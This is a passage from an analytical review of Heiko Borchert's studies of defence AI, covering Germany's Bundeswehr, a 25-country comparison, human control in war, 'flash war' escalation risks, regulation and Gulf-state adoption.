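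The preference for protection has weakened. Germany has decided to buy loitering munitions, which are weapons for attack. Werner (2026), in *Kriegstüchtig(er) durch KI?*, counts this decision among the Bundeswehr's first AI purchases. The journalist Wilhelmine Stenglin reported that the armed forces still had no AI strategy when they approved these weapons. Structural pacifism implies the opposite, that officials settle questions of legitimacy before they buy anything controversial. The war in Ukraine seems to have changed what German politicians will accept faster than the study predicted. It had stated that the old preference would "undoubtedly" continue.

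The commitment to human control has not changed. In August 2026, Bundeswehr (2026) summarized the AI strategy by saying that people should continue to make the important decisions, with support from AI systems. The largest recent effort, which also fits the study's description of AI as an aid to commanders, is the Bundeswehr's evaluation of 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions, according to The Straits Times' *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026). Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the cyber command, hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and expects full use in 2028.

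Small steps also remain common. Werner works at the German Institute for Defence and Strategic Studies, a Bundeswehr think tank. In June 2026 he judged that the armed forces still seemed to treat AI as a supplement to traditional weapons and concepts rather than using its full potential. His assessment matches the 2023 study even after three years of rising budgets, which suggests that money was not the only obstacle. Defense Minister Boris Pistorius is more positive. In a report by the news agency dpa, *Pistorius: Truppe ist weiter als viele denken* ("the troops are further along than many think"), he said that the Bundeswehr was already investing heavily in new technology and rejected criticism of its purchasing. Both could be right, because an army can buy a lot of new equipment without changing how it fights.

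Werner's work also points to a weakness in the study's treatment of ethics. Borchert and colleagues present the search for public acceptance mainly as something that holds back performance. Werner argues that society will accept a comprehensive military AI doctrine only if it has a sound ethical basis. On this view, building legitimacy helps make the weapons usable, since a later government could withdraw a system that voters reject. The best reply is the study's own proposal to turn Germany's interest in ethics into an asset by giving allies a digital laboratory for testing the responsible use of AI.

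### Four tasks for Germany

The study ends by recommending that Germany decide what AI is for, include it in defense industrial policy, set out its international ambitions, and write workable certification rules.

Borchert and his co-authors wanted a roadmap, with dates, linking each type of AI to command, reconnaissance, weapons effects or support. They expected an official implementation strategy by the end of 2023. The German defense ministry (BMVg) issued a new AI concept only in August 2026. The concept treats the European Union's legal definition of an AI system as binding (BMVg 2026). Together with Daum's timetable, it shows that Germany has begun this kind of planning, although late. The public cannot judge how closely AI is tied to military needs, because the ministry keeps the full version of its capability profile secret.

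The study recommends sorting AI in the roadmap by DARPA's three waves, but this method is flawed because people disagree about what the third wave is. GhostPlay's members use the label for software they already run, whereas Werner equates it with "strong AI," a system at least as intelligent as a human, which he says does not yet exist. A roadmap that promised third-wave AI by a certain year could therefore mean very different things.

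**Industrial policy.** In 2020 the government called AI a key national technology, yet the defense ministry said that driving AI development was not its role. More than 70 universities had pledged to avoid defense research. The study recommends clearer export rules and terms on which the Bundeswehr and companies share data. In July 2026, ntv's *Bundeswehr will Waffensysteme mit KI aufrüsten können* reported that the Bundeswehr wants open software architectures in all future arms orders, so that it can add AI to weapons more quickly. Open architectures could give software companies access to systems that large manufacturers control, but they do not settle the questions about exports and data.

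The study suggests that Germany could lead a group of allies by sharing computing centers, AI-controlled opponents for training, or its test laboratory for ethics. The clearest recent step is a partnership with Ukraine, which the two governments agreed on April 14, 2026. According to the BMVg, it covers air defense, joint ventures, especially for drone production, and joint research and development. Ukraine has the most recent combat experience, so cooperating with it could prove more valuable than the study's proposals. But Germany has followed the study's suggestion only in part, because this is an arms partnership and does not give it a leading role in defense AI.

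The manufacturer of a tank or aircraft is responsible for the whole system, so it can resist changes by an outside software company. If an update alters how a weapon behaves, somebody has to test the weapon again and accept liability. Open architectures make such updates technically easier, so deciding who does this becomes more urgent. The European Union's AI Act offers little help, because it exempts systems used only for military purposes. Germany has shown less public progress on certification than on the other three tasks.

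To address the certification problem, the study recommends testing updates in an AI-enhanced simulation. Its advice on purpose and on international ambition also involves simulation, so three of the four tasks lead to the kind of product that GhostPlay develops. The advice may still be right, but the limits of GhostPlay's experiments apply here too, so Germany would need trials with real weapons and an authority willing to approve the result.

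## The comparison of 25 countries and the studies that followed

Germany was one of 25 cases in a larger project. In 2022 Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky began commissioning studies of how individual countries use defense AI. Springer published shorter, updated versions in 2024 as *The Very Long Game* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky 2024), a 603-page book that is free to download. Borchert wrote the introduction, which compares the results.

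### Six questions for each country

The book covers 14 members of NATO or the European Union and 11 other countries: Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine. Borchert thought that most writing on military AI speculated about how it might change war, while the few comparative books covered only a handful of countries. He and his co-editors wanted to know what armed forces were already doing with AI.

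Every chapter therefore answers the same six questions: how the country thinks about defense AI, develops it, organizes for it, funds it, fields it and trains people to use it. The list adapts a checklist that military planners use to make sure new equipment comes with suitable doctrine, organization and training. The Dutch chapter, by Marierose Heineken-van Dooren and Roy Lindelauf, and Borchert's remarks on the Netherlands in the introduction give these answers:

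| Question | The Netherlands |
|---|---|
| Thinking | AI should strengthen existing capabilities under human oversight, and the defense ministry wants to work in a "data-driven" way by 2035 |
| Developing | Experiments on autonomous systems, decision-making and intelligence, predictive maintenance, safety, and business operations |
| Organizing | A chief information officer and a Data Science Center of Excellence, whose experts advise the forces' warfare centers |
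| Funding | At least 2 percent of defense spending for research and technology of all kinds |
| Fielding | Some AI arrives inside weapons from the United States or Israel |
| Training | Courses for personnel at all levels, including on ethics |

The framework makes it easy to see where a country has a policy and where it only has a plan. It also exposes gaps. The Dutch funding figure, for example, covers all defense research and does not show how much goes to AI. The Netherlands lets only TNO, a state-owned research organization, develop algorithms closely tied to how its forces plan and fight, so it treats some software as too sensitive for private companies. This restriction does not fit neatly under any of the six questions.

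Borchert notes that the chapters rely on public sources and expert interviews and describe the situation in late 2023 and early 2024. He acknowledges that his summary is selective and sometimes treats a single project as a national priority, which can make that project look more important or more mature than it is. He declines to rank the countries because no single measure captures how far each has come in concepts, organization, technology and operations.

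### Similar plans, slow adoption

Borchert finds three motives for adopting defense AI. Some countries respond to a particular threat, as China and the United States do to each other. Others, including France, Italy and Denmark, fear falling behind. Most see AI mainly as a way to get more out of the forces they have, and these countries tend to have the vaguest priorities. The groups overlap so much that they explain little about any one country. Greece belongs to two and Taiwan to all three.

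Borchert was surprised to find no real disruptor among the 25 countries. He sorts them by whether their AI depends on collected data or reasons in context, and by whether they want machines to assist people or act alone. All 25 fall in the same field of his chart, with data-driven AI under human control. A move to context-aware, "third-wave" AI or a looser interpretation of the human in the loop could break this pattern. He considers the United States most likely to move first, followed by China, and names Ukraine, Israel and Turkey as other candidates.

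Borchert's chart makes the countries look more alike than his text does. He writes that Turkey and Ukraine were already moving toward machines that act alone, yet the chart groups them with the other countries. He also concedes that disruption usually becomes visible only in retrospect, so a comparison from early 2024 could show that no country had announced a break with current practice, but it could not rule out that some had begun one.

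The finding that projects stall is better supported. Most countries field AI through experiments or single projects, and few of these become official procurement programs. Borchert describes two "valleys of death," one between an idea and a product ready for sale, and another between research and procurement inside the defense ministry. Project Maven, an American program that uses AI to analyze video and images, made progress as a small separate team but met resistance when it had to join the regular organization. France's ARTEMIS.IA program was supposed to choose the best proposals through competition, but loopholes in its design let participants avoid competing.

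A strong civilian technology sector did not solve the problem. Estonia is known for its digital government, but its military was conservative and had more urgent needs. In Taiwan and South Korea, commercial and defense companies worked largely separately. According to Chatham House, younger companies such as Germany's Helsing and the American firm Anduril have since entered the defense market as spending has risen. But ICDS's *The Neo-Prime Time* (2026) warns that Europe risks falling behind in adopting military AI, so new suppliers have not removed the obstacles on the buyers' side.

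Many countries get AI by buying weapons that contain it, such as the American F-35 fighter. Borchert calls this "learning by procuring." It is quick, but it can crowd out local products, and the buyer may not know exactly what it has bought. He cites the head of Israel's missile defense organization, who said in 2023 that Israel would integrate its air defense algorithms into Finland's command system. Borchert asks how deeply countries will let foreign algorithms into their systems and how much say they will have in adjusting them. He is applying to software a question from his work on economic security, which is who controls a flow that others depend on.

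Spending proved the hardest thing to compare. The figures range from a few hundred thousand euros or dollars a year to almost $5 billion in the United States, but countries define their budget categories differently and often hide AI inside larger programs. Borchert proposes an international classification that would record:

- what a country pays for, such as computing hardware, data, models and simulations;
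- how well the AI performs its task, measured for an image classifier by its error rate and for tactical AI by how easily an opponent can exploit its mistakes;
- what the armed forces gain, for example whether an air defense unit hits more targets with less ammunition.

The proposal is sensible, although its last item would require armed forces to publish results they normally keep secret. Even basic terms remain unsettled. In October 2026, Warner and Romansky were still calling for a common way to talk about military AI across services, agencies and countries in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*.

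### Doubts about data and language models

All the armed forces in the book treat data as a strategic asset, but Borchert thinks they have copied the wrong model, that of consumer technology companies. These companies have plenty of data because users hand it over in return for services, whereas armies have little, and the staff, computing power, energy and bandwidth needed to process it become scarcer in war. Data also describes the past, while an enemy changes its behavior and jams the networks that carry new information. Borchert concludes that a focus on data is likely to slow the military use of AI, and he recommends decentralized systems that learn for themselves, the kind GhostPlay develops.

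In *Book Review* (Australian Army Journal, 2025), Hamilton and Hepworth called the book the most comprehensive analysis of its type. They share the concern about data and add that enemies may corrupt the data a system learns from or receives in the field. But they want to adapt the data-centered approach rather than replace it, by bringing computing power closer to the front and letting specialists there adjust the software to their unit's needs. They also point out that artificial data require developers to make assumptions about future enemies and surroundings. GhostPlay's simulation has the same weakness.

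Borchert's claim has not held up well as a forecast of the pace of adoption. According to the law firm CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026), AI tools were processing satellite images, analyzing drone footage, detecting cyber threats and supporting logistics by May 2026. Most of these tasks involve finding patterns in data. A long war also produces a great deal of drone footage, which eases the data shortage for the countries fighting it.

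He could still be right in his narrower argument that AI trained on past data performs badly when an enemy changes tactics. Widespread use of AI does not refute this, because analyzing images is a different task from outwitting an opponent.

Borchert had similar doubts about language models, the technology behind chatbots. China had experimented with using them to command swarms. He expected such swarms to struggle in battle because the models would probably be poor at inventing tactics that an enemy could not easily copy. Armed forces have since shown much more interest in these models. Chatham House reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each signed deals with the US Department of Defense by 2025. In November 2026, ICDS argued that Europe's NATO members need their own advanced models to coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in other domains without American help.

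The deals show demand, but they do not show success in commanding swarms. But language models have become far more capable since early 2024, so a judgment about the models of that time is weak evidence about current ones. A fair test would compare a swarm commanded by a language model with one using GhostPlay's tactics, each against an opponent that neither had faced before.

### Human control in war

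Borchert argues that war changes which uses of AI a government will accept, citing Ukraine and Israel as examples. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which makes human control harder to maintain and gives the armed forces a reason to let the drone finish its mission on its own. Hamilton and Hepworth reach the same conclusion from the Ukrainian chapter, where human oversight increasingly appears as a "formality" that holds autonomous systems back. They add that Ukraine has since claimed that AI helped some drones strike after losing contact with their operators during Operation Spider's Web, its 2025 attack on Russian airfields.

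The Israeli example is weaker. Borchert quotes a military spokesperson who said in October 2023 that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy," but the remark was about bombing in Gaza, not AI. It does fit his more specific point that people, not the technology by itself, lower the threshold for using AI in combat. So having a person in the loop does not guarantee restraint, which also depends on what that person has been told to accept.

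Borchert recognizes that one cannot tell from two countries at war whether the change will last, and he asks whether wartime norms will survive the return to peace. Germany, which is not at war, has so far changed which weapons it buys but not its commitment to human control.

He also warns against assuming that authoritarian states adopt military AI more easily. The chapters on China, Iran and Russia describe rival institutions, powerful arms industries that resist outsiders, and leaders who will not risk their regimes on immature technology. Sam Bresnick, an outside analyst, likewise wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024 that China faces "several organizational and political hurdles"; Borchert shared the article. The evidence is thinner for these countries than for democracies, because their armed forces publish less and their experts speak less freely. Countries that face similar obstacles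 may also adopt military AI at different speeds. Borchert himself cites the view that Russia is getting better at passing battlefield lessons to its industry.

### Unexpected behavior

Borchert argues that armed forces will lose the chance to surprise an enemy if they suppress all unexpected behavior by machines. He objects to the common view that such behavior is a sign of danger, using a 2023 New York Times report on the Valkyrie, an experimental pilotless aircraft of the US Air Force. The report described "emergent behavior" as a drone acting in a potentially harmful way. In the case Borchert discusses, the aircraft went into a series of rolls that its operators did not expect. The rolls let it make better use of its infrared sensors.

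Borchert is right that unexpected behavior is not necessarily harmful. But the operators could call the rolls useful only after examining them, and the officer in the report was doing that by comparing the aircraft's flight with its simulations. Borchert accepts that armed forces must be able to explain and verify such behavior before they certify a system. That requirement is hard to combine with surprise as a goal, because a test can cover only situations that somebody has thought of or that a simulation has produced.

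### Flash wars

The American defense analyst Paul Scharre made the best-known case for a more serious danger in his 2018 book *Army of None*. He starts from the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. Competing companies do not show each other their algorithms, so nobody could predict how the programs would interact. Rival armies are even more secretive. If their machines react to each other faster than people can follow, a small incident could grow into a "flash war" that neither government wanted. No authority could halt the fighting the way stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too quickly.

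Suppose each side's software answers every attack with one that is 20 percent larger. After 25 replies, the attacks are about 95 times their original size (1.2²⁵ ≈ 95), even though neither program has malfunctioned and the designers might have considered the rule moderate. Physical weapons slow this escalation because missiles take time to arrive and stocks run out. Such limits apply less to cyberattacks and to weapons already within range of their targets.

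Borchert replies that the idea wrongly assumes that AI keeps going in one direction and cannot stop. He writes that third-wave AI would withdraw when confusing signals warranted it and de-escalate when that would serve better than pressing on.

He supports this with a 2014 book by Hofstetter, whose company is a partner in GhostPlay. A book can explain how such a system might work, but the claim needs a demonstration. GhostPlay's published experiments measure whether drones complete a mission or a gun survives an attack. The published results do not show how often the agents recognize a false alarm, or whether two opposing systems can end a fight that neither side's commanders want.

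The reply also leaves part of Scharre's argument unanswered. Two systems that understand the situation and are able to stop could still escalate if each calculates that the side that pauses first will lose. Training against a capable opponent might even teach them to expect this, unless their designers reward restraint. According to Borchert himself, almost all the countries in the book were concentrating on second-wave AI, so the promised safeguard would not apply to the systems they had.

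Scharre's case has gaps too. It relies heavily on an analogy with financial markets, and no known war has started this way. The fighting between Iran and Israel is an obvious place to look for evidence, and TRENDS's *From Conventional to Smart Deterrence* examines it on the hypothesis that AI speeds up decisions and changes how deterrence works. But a flash war would also require machines on both sides that could escalate without human approval. The danger is still plausible enough to justify limits on automatic retaliation, and Borchert's reply gives no good reason to drop them.

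### Regulation

Borchert looks at the motives behind regulation as well as its principles. He thinks Russia and China support global rules on military AI mainly to restrain the United States, and that the United States may want rules that spare it surprises on the battlefield. India supports responsible use but did not sign the call for action from a 2023 international summit on the subject. Estonia and Finland worry that too much regulation could hold back ethically justified technology and hurt business. Borchert's suspicion of governments' motives is useful, but a rule can be worth having even if some governments support it for selfish reasons.

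Borchert expects third-wave AI to be hard to control through export restrictions. It needs less data, so denying a country data would achieve little. It still needs a lot of computing power, which governments can restrict, but better mathematics may reduce that need. He expects the technology to spread slowly because it is difficult to master, but to be hard to contain once it spreads.

### The Gulf states and the second series

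In October 2025, Borchert reported that the book had been accessed more than 300,000 times. By then the Observatory had begun a second series of country studies, starting with Pakistan in July 2025 and Poland in September.

He wrote one of the new studies himself. *Bonds That Separate*, which the Observatory released on October 21, 2025, covers defense AI in Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It combines his earlier work on Gulf arms industries with his work on defense AI.

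The region is a good test of his question about foreign algorithms. In the 2024 introduction, he thought China, Russia and Turkey could lead the spread of defense AI across the Middle East because of their export plans. *US-China AI Competition in the Arab Gulf* describes a different contest, in which the United States uses military AI to bind its Gulf allies and China tries to win them away, while the Gulf states gain room to maneuver between the two. Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Private algorithms and public force*, finds that Gulf states, particularly the Emirates, are adopting military AI through private technology firms, and that parts of military decision-making are shifting to systems largely outside direct state control.

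A few months after Borchert's study appeared, Iran fired about 7,000 drones and missiles at countries in the Gulf region over six weeks. Defenders intercepted around 85 percent of them, according to Semafor's *Gulf looks to diversify its security alliances*. Roughly 1,000 got through. The article attributes the success to defenses that depend heavily on foreign weapons, maintenance and training, but it does not separate out AI's contribution. Accounts of Gulf defense AI from 2025 need updating to cover this war.

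Other authors wrote the remaining studies. *A careful walk on thin ice* (Ario Bimo and Jatmiko, 2025) covers Indonesia, *Controlled adaptation and integration* (Fiott, 2026) covers Belgium, *Fragmented efforts* (Moralez and Rivas, 2026) covers Brazil, and *Small force, big data* (Steff, 2026) covers New Zealand. The university library credits Gary Schaal, not Borchert, as editor or contributor of all four, so Borchert is connected with them as the Observatory's co-director.

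The new countries widen the sample beyond major arms producers and states in acute conflict. Some forces are still at an early stage of adopting AI. The New Zealand Defence Force (NZDF), for example, stated in *OIA 2025 5407 AI and AWS policy* (2025), a reply to a public information request, that it was trying out AI tools for research but was not using AI operationally.

Borchert's next overview is "Ambivalent Acceleration," a chapter for *Living with AI*, a Springer collection edited by Frank Schmiedchen and others. HCSS still lists it as forthcoming on a page that includes an article from January 2026. According to its subtitle, war, battlefield deployment and money are pushing defense AI forward, while fundamental questions remain unresolved. The emphasis differs markedly from that of his 2024 introduction, which focused on stalled projects and a preoccupation with data that he expected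 to slow armies down.
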